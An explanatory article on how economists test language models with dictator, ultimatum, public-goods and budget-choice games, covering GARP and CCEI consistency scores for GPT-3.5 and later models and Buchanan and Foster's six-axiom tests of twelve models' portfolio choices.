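# Economic rationality and social preferences of language models in experimental games

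## The games, and how a language model is made to play them

Economists use experimental games, which are short tasks with fixed rules and real money, to study how people weigh their own interests against other people's. A player divides a sum, accepts or refuses a division, or decides how much to pay into a shared pot. Since 2022, economists and computer scientists have given the same tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write a reply one fragment of text at a time.

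A session can be very short. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers tell the model that it is a decision maker partnered with another player, and that its role is to divide $100. It must answer with one whole number, the amount in dollars that the other player gets. Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers 50. It gives up no money, because the $100 is imaginary, whereas a student who gave that answer in a laboratory would go home with $50 less than the rules allowed. An economist would read the student's choice as a sign of concern for the other player, or at least of respect for a norm.

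The meaning of such an answer is therefore open to dispute. Researchers have asked whether a model's choices are coherent enough for a single scoring rule to describe them, whether they show human-like fairness, and what either finding implies about the model's values. Most of the experiments used small or older models, so each result applies only to the models tested, as they were at the time.

### Three games and how people play them

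In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A payoff-maximizing player (also called *homo economicus*), who chooses whatever earns them the most money, keeps the whole sum because the recipient cannot retaliate. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier dictator-game experiments, found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. A model that always gives half is therefore giving much more than the average person.

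The human figure also depends on the design. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Dictator games* describes a 2014 recheck by Zhang and Ortmann, who found Engel's results robust with one important exception. Engel had reported no significant effect from letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option clearly lowers giving.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum, and if the responder refuses it, both get nothing. If both players maximize their own payoffs, the responder accepts any offer above zero, and the proposer, foreseeing this, offers the smallest amount possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% of the total and a rejection rate of 16%. Responders refused less often when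 the offered share or the total sum was larger.

Refusing an offer costs the responder money, so self-interest can hardly explain a refusal in a game played only once. An offer of 40% is more ambiguous, because it could come from a generous proposer or from a selfish one who expects responders to reject lower offers. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, and the average offer is lower. This suggests that part of the ultimatum offer is meant to avoid refusal, although the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

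In the public-goods game each player keeps money or pays into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, illustrates it with four students who hold $5 each. Every student puts some amount in an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it among the four. In general, with N players and a multiplier a, a player who starts with z and contributes c earns

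z − c + (a/N) × (total contributions).

Here a/N is 2/4, so each contributed dollar returns only 50 cents to its contributor. Contributing loses money for the individual whenever a/N is below 1 and makes money for the group whenever a is above 1. If each player maximizes their own payoff, nobody contributes and everyone leaves with $5, although all four would leave with $10 if they all contributed everything. A student who keeps the $5 while the other three contribute everything leaves with $12.50, and the others leave with $7.50 each.

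People usually contribute 40% to 60% of the group optimum, according to Ledyard, and contributions tend to fall when the game repeats. In a 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, they fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the tenth. Players in that experiment also contributed much more when the private return was higher, on average 26% when a contributed token returned 0.30 to its owner and 58% when it returned 0.75. A later survey, *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010), describes many participants as conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect the group to contribute more. A fair comparison with a model therefore needs to use the same return and the same round, and to account for what the prompt tells the model about the other players.

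### Coherence and content

These games can all show how much a player gives, but a fourth kind of experiment, the budget-choice task, can also show whether the player's choices are consistent with one another. The player spends a fixed number of points on two goods whose prices vary from round to round. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, turned the dictator game into such a task by making the two goods "money for me" and "money for the other person". Their 176 economics students divided between 40 and 100 tokens in each of eight or eleven rounds, and a token's value depended on who received it. When a kept token was worth 30 cents and a passed one 10 cents, students passed an average of 8.0 out of 40 tokens. When the values were reversed, they passed 12.8. At equal values they gave away 23% of the budget, slightly less than Engel's average.

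Varying the prices makes it possible to test whether a player's choices are consistent. Any single gift, from nothing to everything, fits some account of what the giver wants, but several choices from overlapping budgets can contradict one another. Economists look for contradictions in revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from choices rather than statements. A player who picks outcome A when B was affordable has revealed a preference for A over B. If a set of budget choices contains no contradictions of this kind, a condition defined exactly by the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), some utility function can explain them all. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that the chooser always picks the available outcome with the highest number.

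That definition doesn't tie the number to the chooser's own money. Two rounds from Andreoni and Miller's experiment, each with 60 tokens, illustrate this. In round one, a kept token is worth 10 cents and a passed token 20 cents; in round two, the values are reversed. The table gives the payoffs, the chooser's own first, for four choosers who follow simple rules.

| Chooser | Round one | Round two | What the utility function counts |
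|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly selfish | $6 / $0 | $12 / $0 | Own payoff |
| Perfectly generous | $0 / $12 | $0 / $6 | The other's payoff |
| Equal splitter | $4 / $4 | $4 / $4 | The smaller of the two payoffs |
| Total maximizer | $0 / $12 | $12 / $0 | The sum of both payoffs |

The selfish chooser and the generous one are equally coherent, though they make opposite choices. The total maximizer can look erratic because it gives everything away in one round and nothing in the next, but it always allocates the money to the player for whom it is worth most.

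An incoherent chooser might keep 50 of 60 tokens in round one, earning $5 and giving the other player $2, but keep only 10 in round two, earning $2 and giving the other player $5. In each round, the chooser could have had the other round's outcome for 45 tokens. No utility function that increases with either player's payoff can explain both choices, because it would have to rank each outcome above the other.

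Two questions run through all the experiments on language models: whether a player's choices are coherent, and what they favour. The games measure one part of what choices favour, social preferences, which are the weight that a chooser's decisions give to other people's payoffs. Andreoni and Miller found that nearly all their students chose coherently but differed widely in what they favoured, so knowing that a player is coherent doesn't show whether the player is kind. A utility function could explain the choices of all but 3 of the 176 students, whereas 78% of simulated players who chose at random over eight rounds violated the axioms. Of the students, 40 were perfectly selfish, 25 always equalized payoffs and 11 sent the tokens wherever they were worth most, while the rest were close to one of these patterns. (The perfectly generous chooser in the table is hypothetical.)

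Different motives can produce the same gift. In the best-known formula for social preferences, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, unequal payoffs lower a player's utility. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) instead uses a formula based on norms. A player whose cooperation c falls short of the norm c* has utility x − γ(c − c*)², where x is the player's own payoff and γ is the strength of the wish to comply. Because the shortfall is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty. Someone who splits $100 equally may dislike unequal payoffs or may believe that an equal split is the norm, and the division alone does not show which.

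### From a prompt to a recorded choice

A model receives its part in the game as text, usually split between a system prompt, which sets the role and standing instructions, and a user prompt, which makes the request. Researchers word these prompts differently. The system prompt in *BehaviorBench* (2026) tells the model that it is playing an economics game. The one in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) reads, in full, "Standard allocation experiment", and the user prompt then asks how many dollars the model chooses to "give away" to an anonymous participant. The exchange at the start of this section mentions neither a game nor an experiment. The available payoffs are the same each time, so any difference in replies caused by the wording is a framing effect.

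Because of this sensitivity, one reply to one prompt is weak evidence. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) therefore used ten neutral versions of the dictator-game instructions and ran each ten times, for up to 100 observations per model and condition. It also varied the system prompt, from an empty one to realistic ones for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini, because commercial products rarely run a model without one. Each model first answered freely, then recorded from its own answer how much it kept and gave, or that it refused to play. This makes free answers easy to count, but if a model misreads its own reply, the error enters the data.

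Each repeated run normally starts in a fresh session, so the model cannot see its earlier answers. Replies still vary because the software draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. The software divides each logit by a setting called temperature, then converts the results into probabilities. A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. If "50" and "0" are the only candidates and the logit for "50" is two units higher, the software draws "50" 88% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 2, and almost always at 0.25.

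The effect of temperature differs a good deal between models. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) covers 216 versions of matching pennies, a two-player game in which one side wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Qwen3.8 made the same choice in every reply in 122 of the versions at temperature 0.25, but in only 2 at the highest temperature the researchers kept. For Gemma 4, the count fell from 201 to 152. Some of the spread in a model's answers therefore comes from the experimenter's choice of temperature. This spread also differs from the spread in a human experiment, where 100 answers come from 100 people, because 100 replies from one model show only how one system behaves under one setting.

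A persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a described person, also changes what the experiment measures. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* inserts a single word into an otherwise unchanged prompt to make the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Replies under a persona show how well the model can play a role, and only replies without one are evidence of its default behavior.

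The other choice is whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The dictator-game prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* has two versions of its ending, one that asks for only the answer and one that asks the model to think step by step first and put the answer on the last line. With the second ending, the model generates its number from text that includes its own written reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning at length before any answer, so these models do something similar without being asked.

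### Stakes that exist only as words

Nobody pays the model in these experiments. The $100 exists only as text in the prompt, and in most cases so does the recipient.

When economists run these experiments with people, they tie real money to the answers. Andreoni and Miller told their students that each point was worth 10 cents and that the experimenter would pick one decision at random and carry it out with another student as the recipient. Any decision might be the one that counted, so students had reason to take each one seriously. The researchers also chose one of the students to confirm that the payments followed the promised procedure. Niszczota and Antoniou asked people only to rate how appropriate various splits are, but still offered a £0.50 bonus for matching the most common rating. Both studies used money because people lose nothing by answering generously or carelessly in an unpaid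 questionnaire, whereas a player who gives away real money shows what the gift is worth to them.

The human evidence does not support the idea that unpaid play is simply kinder than paid play, so it gives no basis for adjusting a model's generosity downward by a fixed amount. Ledyard reports a 1992 analysis by Sally of 130 treatments from 37 public-goods and related studies, in which contributions were higher when players earned money. Ledyard found this surprising and thought that Sally had missed some interesting experiments, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

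Researchers can at least vary the imaginary sum. *Do Language Models Mix?* found that a tenfold increase in the stated prize moved a model's average choices by at most 4.4 percentage points. This result cannot distinguish a model that ignores the money from a player who understands the game, because in matching pennies theory predicts no change when all the prizes grow in proportion. People hardly change their play in similar games either. The ultimatum game offers a better comparison because people do respond to the size of the sum. In the pooled results of Oosterbeek and colleagues, when the sum was larger, proposers offered a smaller share of it and responders refused less often.

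## Dividing a budget: GPT-3.5 and the test for consistent choice

Nearly all the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment chose consistently when the price of giving varied. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, and found its choices more consistent than people's. They presented this as the first study of a GPT model's economic rationality. How much we can conclude from the finding depends on what the test can detect.

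### How the test works

Suppose a chooser has 100 points to spend on two goods in each of two rounds. In round one, a unit of the first good costs 1 point and a unit of the second costs 2, and the chooser buys 20 of the first and 40 of the second, written (20, 40). In round two the prices swap, and it buys (40, 20). Each purchase uses the whole budget, but in each round the other round's purchase would have cost only 40 + 40 = 80 points.

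Choosing one bundle directly reveals a preference for it over another if the other was also within budget. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have left points over, because the chooser could have had that bundle and something more. In the example, the choices in the two rounds reveal strict preferences that contradict each other.

A chooser can also reveal a preference indirectly. If it picks A when it could have had B, and in another round picks B when it could have had C, it has revealed a preference for A over C, even if no round offered both. GARP requires that if a chooser has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain of any length, it never buys B when A would have cost less than the whole budget. Chen and colleagues cite a 1958 result by Rose that with only two goods, checking pairs of choices amounts to checking chains. The chain part of the condition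 therefore adds almost nothing in an experiment with two goods.

GARP matters because of a theorem that Afriat published in 1967. A set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them, where well-behaved means continuous, concave and increasing in both goods. (Concavity means, roughly, that a mixture of two bundles is never worth less than the average of the two.) Nobody has to search through all possible functions to find out. It is enough to look for two numbers per round: a utility level u for the bundle bought, and a positive number λ for what an extra point would have been worth. The data pass exactly when such numbers exist and satisfy, for every pair of rounds s and t,

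uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at round t's prices − cost of bundle t at round t's prices).

In the example, the bracket is 80 − 100 = −20 in both directions, so u₂ − u₁ must be at most −20λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ must be at most −20λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

The theorem implies that a chooser who passes the test behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function, whether or not it computes one. Many different utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices, as Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*.

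GARP is also a pass-or-fail condition, and one small slip in 25 rounds is enough to fail it. The CCEI measures how severe a failure is. To compute it, economists multiply every round's budget by the same fraction e when they decide which other bundles were affordable, and find the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, at any e above 0.80 the chooser could have bought the other bundle with points to spare. At 0.80 the other bundle uses up the reduced budget, so the strict preferences disappear and the CCEI is 0.80. Loosely speaking, the chooser wasted a fifth of its points. A CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper.

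The index is lenient in some respects. A contradiction needs all its links, so it disappears as soon as the weakest one breaks, however severe the others are. If the chooser had bought (48, 4) in round two, a bundle that would have cost only 56 points in round one, the mistake would look worse, but the CCEI would still be 0.80. Andrews adds that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if one of the bundles would have cost exactly the whole budget. Such ties are practically impossible when prices are drawn at random from a continuous range. Chen and colleagues also computed three other indices, including the money pump index, which measures how much an adversary could in principle extract by trading against the contradictions. GPT-3.5 did better than people on all three.

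### What GPT-3.5 chose

In each run of the experiment the model went through 25 rounds, dividing 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The researchers used four pairs of goods, which they call preference domains:

- risk: two assets, of which only one pays out, each with a 50% chance
- time: a payment today and a payment in one month
- social: money for the decision maker and money for another, randomly matched participant
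- food: meat and tomatoes

The researchers ran each domain 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions, at temperature 0, a setting at which the model's answers hardly vary. For comparison, 347 people from a representative US sample did the same tasks. They were randomly assigned to three versions of the experiment, so only some of them produced the main human figures.

The researchers used a system prompt to instruct GPT-3.5 to act as "a human decision maker", choose the solutions it liked most, and answer in every round. They chose this wording to keep the model from declining to decide because it is an AI. The wording also gives the model a light persona, so the results describe GPT-3.5 in the role of a person.

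GPT-3.5's mean CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999 across the four domains, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. Out of 100 runs in each domain, the number with no GARP violations was 95 for risk, 89 for time, 81 for social choices and 92 for food. GPT-3.5's lead over people is statistically clear but small. In the social domain, GPT-3.5 wasted 0.3% of the budget, while people wasted 3.3%. Chen and colleagues also collected results from earlier experiments with people, in which the CCEI averaged 0.918.

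In some experiments, almost any set of choices would score well on consistency. If one round's prices are higher for both goods than another's, the two rounds cannot contradict each other, so an experiment full of such pairs would pass everyone. In 1987, Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating choosers who pick a random point on each budget line and counting how many violate GARP. In this experiment 99.9% of them did, so GPT-3.5 was not answering at random. However, the check cannot rule out a chooser who follows a mechanical rule.

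Because most of the choices were coherent, Chen and colleagues could go on to estimate what they favoured. For the social domain they fitted the function

U = [α·s^ρ + (1 − α)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where s is the payment to self and o the payment to the other person. The weight α is 1 for a purely selfish chooser, 0.5 for one who counts both payments equally, and 0 for one who cares only about the other. The curvature ρ describes the trade-off between equality and efficiency. At ρ = 1 the chooser sends points wherever they are worth most, and as ρ falls it gives up more and more money to keep the two payments close.

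The fitted weight on self was 0.512 for GPT-3.5 and 0.735 for people, and the curvatures were 0.520 and 0.330. Under the formula, when a point is worth the same to both players, a chooser with GPT-3.5's parameters keeps 52 of the 100 points and one with the human parameters keeps 82. When a point is worth four times as much to the other player, they keep 20 and 70 respectively. The human parameters come from a pooled fit, and individual people varied far more than GPT-3.5's runs did.

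### The same budgets in other words

Chen and colleagues then changed the presentation in two ways. First, they reversed the wording of prices without changing the budgets, so "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" in the main experiment became 1.25 points for 1 dollar. In the other variation, the model had to name the best of 11 options from the budget line, each a pair of amounts, instead of dividing points itself.

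| Domain | People, main wording | GPT-3.5, main wording | GPT-3.5, reversed wording | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The figures are mean CCEI scores. GPT-3.5 did worst in the social domain with the reversed wording, where 88% of runs scored below 0.9. People also became less consistent under both changes, at least in the risk and time domains, but their scores fell less than GPT-3.5's.

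Trouble with arithmetic is not an obvious explanation for the lower scores. Before the rounds began, the researchers asked the model comprehension questions in each version, such as what it would earn from 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar, and found no misunderstanding in 25 trials. Scores still fell when the model chose from a list of options, which made the arithmetic easier by stating the amounts.

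A second measure, the rank correlation between a good's relative price and the relative amount bought, shows how the choices went wrong. It is −1 if the buyer always buys relatively less as the relative price rises, as sensible buyers generally do, and 0 if the buyer ignores prices. In the main wording, GPT-3.5's average was between −0.951 and −0.992, and people's was between −0.673 and −0.826. With the reversed wording, GPT-3.5's figure rose to −0.053 for risk and to +0.267 in the social domain, where it leaned toward the more expensive payment. The chooser in the example with (20, 40) and (40, 20) makes the same kind of mistake.

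Chen and colleagues conjecture that phrases such as "50-50 split" and "equal split", which are common in text about dividing things, may lead a model to pick the midpoint when the price format is unfamiliar. For lists of options, the common pattern may be "all or nothing", which would lead it to pick the first or last item. They didn't test either idea.

### A rule of thumb can pass

The 50-50 conjecture runs into a difficulty because a chooser who always spends half the points on each good passes GARP perfectly. A chooser who spends k points on good A and 100 − k on good B, at prices p and q, gets k/p units of A and (100 − k)/q units of B. The product of these amounts, k(100 − k)/(pq), is largest at k = 50 whatever the prices. The even split therefore always maximizes the product and also its square root, which is a well-behaved utility function of the kind Afriat's theorem requires. Always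 splitting evenly gives a CCEI of 1 in any number of rounds and a price correlation of exactly −1.

Splitting evenly cannot by itself have produced a CCEI of 0.698 or a correlation of +0.267. GPT-3.5 must have departed from that habit in many rounds, either by switching between patterns or by following some rule that favoured the more expensive good. "All or nothing" choices need not be inconsistent either. If the options run from everything on one good to everything on the other, a model that always picks the last option is as consistent as the perfectly selfish student. Contradictions arise only if it alternates between the two ends. At the prices of the earlier example, a model that puts everything on the more expensive good each time buys (0, 50) and then (50, 0). Each bundle would have cost 50 points in the other round, so the CCEI is 0.50.

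The same reasoning casts even more doubt on the high scores in the main wording. Someone who splits the budget evenly without reading the prices gets a higher CCEI than the average person in the study. A CCEI near 1 is therefore no evidence that a model weighed its options, and neither is a strong price correlation, since an even split gets a perfect score on that measure too.

The fitted parameters suggest that, in the main wording, GPT-3.5 used the shortcut of dividing its points in proportion to the stated returns. Both α and ρ were close to 0.5 in all four domains, and when both equal 0.5, a proportional division is the best choice under the formula. For example, if a point returns 80 cents on one good and 20 cents on the other, the best choice is 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. GPT-3.5 was not splitting its points evenly, since that would have given a curvature close to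 0.

| Domain | The weight α applies to | GPT-3.5: α, ρ | People: α, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The better outcome | 0.508, 0.488 | 0.618, 0.335 |
| Time | Payment today | 0.504, 0.466 | 0.513, 0.981 |
| Social | Payment to self | 0.512, 0.520 | 0.735, 0.330 |
| Food | Meat | 0.501, 0.491 | 0.583, 0.386 |

People treated the four problems differently. They favoured their own payment strongly and meat mildly, and when choosing between payments at two dates, they put nearly everything on the cheaper one. GPT-3.5 treated all four problems much the same way. A fit to pooled choices can't prove that the model used the proportional rule in any given round, but one numerical habit is a simpler explanation than four separate preferences that happen to coincide. On that reading, the weight of 0.512, which Chen and colleagues describe as "more other-regarding", is poor evidence of concern for others,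 because the model gave another person's money about the same weight as it gave tomatoes.

The proportional rule doesn't explain the collapse either, because applying it to the reversed wording would have meant always buying equal amounts of the two goods, which is also coherent. At prices of 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, for example, the model would have put 20 points on the first good and 80 on the second, and bought 16 dollars of each.

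Comparing the two wordings is more informative than either score alone, because a player that bases its choices on the payoffs should choose the same way when only the description changes. GPT-3.5 in 2023 didn't, and its CCEI was near-perfect only with one sentence pattern.

### Tests of later models

The fullest later test comes from a team that includes two of the original researchers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four models: GPT-4o in its November 2024 version, DeepSeek-V3 in its March 2025 version, and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model again did 100 runs of 25 rounds. In the main condition the researchers asked one question at a time and kept the earlier rounds in view. They then tried putting all 25 rounds into a single prompt, and separately replaced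 the free answer with a list of 21 options. The mean CCEI scores for the social domain were:

| Model | One round at a time | All rounds in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The list format that had made GPT-3.5 less consistent lowered the scores of the small models but not of the two large ones. The small models' scores fell even more when they had to answer everything at once, with Qwen2.5-7B dropping from 0.980 to 0.739 in the risk domain. Model size and format evidently interact, so a single CCEI for "language models" would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues don't report results for the reversed price wording, which had reduced the consistency of GPT-3.5's social choices the most, so it remains open whether GPT-4o would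 have stayed consistent under it.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of the personas significantly changed any model's CCEI, but they did change the models' choices in 35.7% of comparisons across a set of economic games. A persona can thus change what a model favours without changing how consistently it chooses. GPT-3.5 was less responsive in the 2023 experiment, where demographic personas changed neither its scores nor its fitted preferences.

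*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports the opposite about occupations. Wen ran OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, under different system prompts. Two sets of "basic" agents averaged CCEI scores of 0.916 and 0.850. An agent assigned the role of economist averaged 0.298, and one assigned the role of biotechnology expert averaged 0.127. Wen concludes that specialization undermines economic rationality.

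There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Wen's table gives the GPT model of Chen and colleagues an average CCEI of 0.873, but their own figures are 0.997 to 0.999. Wen's paper also describes the basic agents as o1-mini in one place and as simple decision rules in another. The biotechnology agent's score of 0.127 is suspiciously low. In the price range that Chen and colleagues used, no good costs more than ten times as much in one round as in another, so a chooser who spends the whole budget can't score below 0.10. If Wen kept to that range, the agent would have had to spend nearly all its points on the more expensive good at extreme prices, in run after run. Yet its average price correlation was −0.175, which indicates a slight lean toward the cheaper good. An error in recording or scoring the answers seems more likely than a job title having such a large effect. Wang and colleagues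 tested occupations on four models and found no effect.

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes a use for the existing test but ran no new one. Developers could generate thousands of budget problems, compute 1 − CCEI from a model's answers, and report it as a measure of incoherence or penalize it in training. No human would need to label correct answers. But training on this penalty alone could simply teach a model to ignore prices, because the even split already scores zero. Andrews writes that a coherent model's objective "could be terrible", and he proposes adding the penalty to other training signals.

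Andrews's proposal would make the test harder in two ways. Chen and colleagues used two goods and 25 rounds, a reasonable load for a human participant, but a model can face many goods and far more budgets, which gives contradictions more chances to appear. Andrews would also describe the same problem in several ways and count contradictions between the descriptions as violations. This can catch a model that is perfectly selfish under one wording and perfectly generous under another. The 2023 experiment scored each wording separately, so it would miss such a model, whose choices are consistent within each wording.

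As of October 2026, no GARP test of that year's leading models was known. In an August 2026 summary of the evidence, Andrews listed three tests of language models: the GPT-3.5 experiment, Wen's, and a 2024 test by Seror that applies GARP to moral questions. Newer models have been tested on other axioms, such as the six that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies to investment choices.

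## Choosing between portfolios: twelve models tested against six axioms

In June 2026 the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster tested models newer than GPT-3.5 in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In each round, a model chose between two investment portfolios, a simpler task than dividing a budget. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around the average. It included an instruction to reply with A or B only and ended with "I choose Option", so that the model answered with a single token.

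Seven of the twelve models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. These were two versions each of Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma, and one of Ministral 3. The other five were proprietary: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. None of the twelve reasoned before answering. The researchers read the open-weight models' logits directly. For the proprietary models, they mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

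### Why logits look like utilities

If a model gives token i the logit uᵢ, the software draws that token at temperature τ with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over every token the model knows. This is the softmax rule. It makes the odds between two options depend only on the gap between their logits.

Daniel McFadden's conditional logit model of 1972 uses the same formula to describe human choices. In McFadden's model, a person gives each option a systematic utility plus a random disturbance and picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities exactly match the softmax rule, with systematic utilities in place of logits and the size of the disturbance in place of the temperature. In their conference slides, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, Buchanan and Foster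 (2026) call this "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor". This is useful in practice because economists have to estimate people's systematic utilities from their choices but can read an open-weight model's logits directly.

The equivalence holds by construction, so it is not evidence that a model has preferences. The softmax rule applies equally to a model with random weights. A consistent ranking within a single prompt is also guaranteed, because logits are numbers and cannot form a cycle. Evidence of a preference can only come from comparing prompts to see whether a portfolio keeps its value when it is paired with a different alternative, listed in a different position or included in a longer list.

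### The six tests

Buchanan and Foster built a set of menus for each axiom:

- Completeness: on any two-option menu, the model should put all its probability on A and B and none on other tokens.
- Reflexivity: when A and B are the same portfolio, each should get half the probability.
- Monotonicity: when one portfolio has both a higher return and a lower risk, it should get the higher probability.
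- Transitivity: on three menus that pair up three portfolios, a model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z.
- Continuity: as one portfolio changes step by step from worse than a fixed reference to better, the model should pass through indifference between the two.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: when a third portfolio that is worse than both others joins the menu, the odds between the first two should stay the same.

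Some of these tests are much harder to pass than others. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would score about 0.5 on transitivity, so a score near 1 is informative. The continuity test only uses paths where the model prefers one end to the reference and the reference to the other end, so its preference must switch somewhere along the path. The model fails only if the switch falls outside the points the researchers checked, and even a sudden jump from strong dislike to strong preference passes.

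### Separating preference from position

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list, which is called position bias. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented most menus twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. Suppose the logit gap in A's favour is +3 when portfolio X is option A, and −1 when portfolio Y is option A. The preference for X and the bonus for being option A add up in the first order and partly cancel in the second. Half the difference between the gaps, (3 − (−1))/2 = 2, is therefore the preference for X, and half their sum, (3 + (−1))/2 = 1, is the bonus.

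At temperature 1, this model would choose X 95% of the time when X comes first and 73% when it comes second. It favours X in both orders because its preference for X is larger than the bonus for coming first. If the preference were only 0.5 and the bonus stayed the same, the model would favour whichever portfolio came first, by 1.5 when that was X and by 0.5 when it was the other portfolio.

The scores for monotonicity, transitivity, continuity and independence all use corrected gaps, so they describe a preference averaged over different orders. The answer to a question asked once reflects both the preference and the bonus. The bonus also varies between sets of menus. For Qwen 3 8B, it averaged +0.3 on the researchers' main set and −1.0 on menus drawn at random.

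### How the models scored

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was above 0.96 for all but the two Llama models. The larger Llama model put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B. The remaining scores varied much more. The last column gives each model's estimated risk aversion, where zero means indifference to risk.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Risk aversion |
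|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
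| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

Most models ranked the portfolios consistently. The lowest transitivity score is 0.957 according to the paper's text, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, meaning one in seven of the chains tested ended in a cycle. That score is based on 25 replies per pair, so chance may have produced some of the cycles among portfolios that the model valued almost equally.

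The models did far worse when choosing between identical portfolios. The reflexivity score is twice the probability of the less likely option, so Llama 3.1 8B's 0.836 corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Nine models scored below 0.1, meaning that on average they gave one of two identical portfolios more than 95% of the probability.

When a model only weakly prefers one portfolio, the order in which the two are shown can decide its choice. The paper's appendix reports how often the seven open-weight models chose the same position before and after the portfolios were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were worth about the same to the model. Always taking the first of two identical portfolios makes no economic difference,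 but these results contradict the main text's conclusion that the bias has no economic consequence.

### How much an irrelevant option matters

If adding a third portfolio multiplies or divides the odds between the first two by a factor x, the independence score is 2/(1 + x). Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4's 0.122 to a factor of about 15. These factors are rough because each score is an average over many menus. With a factor of 15, a model that preferred X to Y two times out of three would prefer X to Y either 97% or 12% of the time after the third portfolio was added.

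Removing an unlikely option can also shift a model's answers outside finance. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is in life. A model might assign 84% probability to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing "not at all important", which had almost no probability, might change those figures to 75% and 15%.

Comparing models on this score is risky because it measures the change in logits without adjusting for how large each model's logits usually are. Buchanan and Foster also estimated a scale for each model, which is how far its logits move per unit of utility. One unit is worth a percentage point of return before any penalty for risk. The scale was 1.482 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. A portfolio would need an advantage of 18 units for Llama to favour it by two to one, so Llama's preferences are too weak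 for an extra option to disturb them much.

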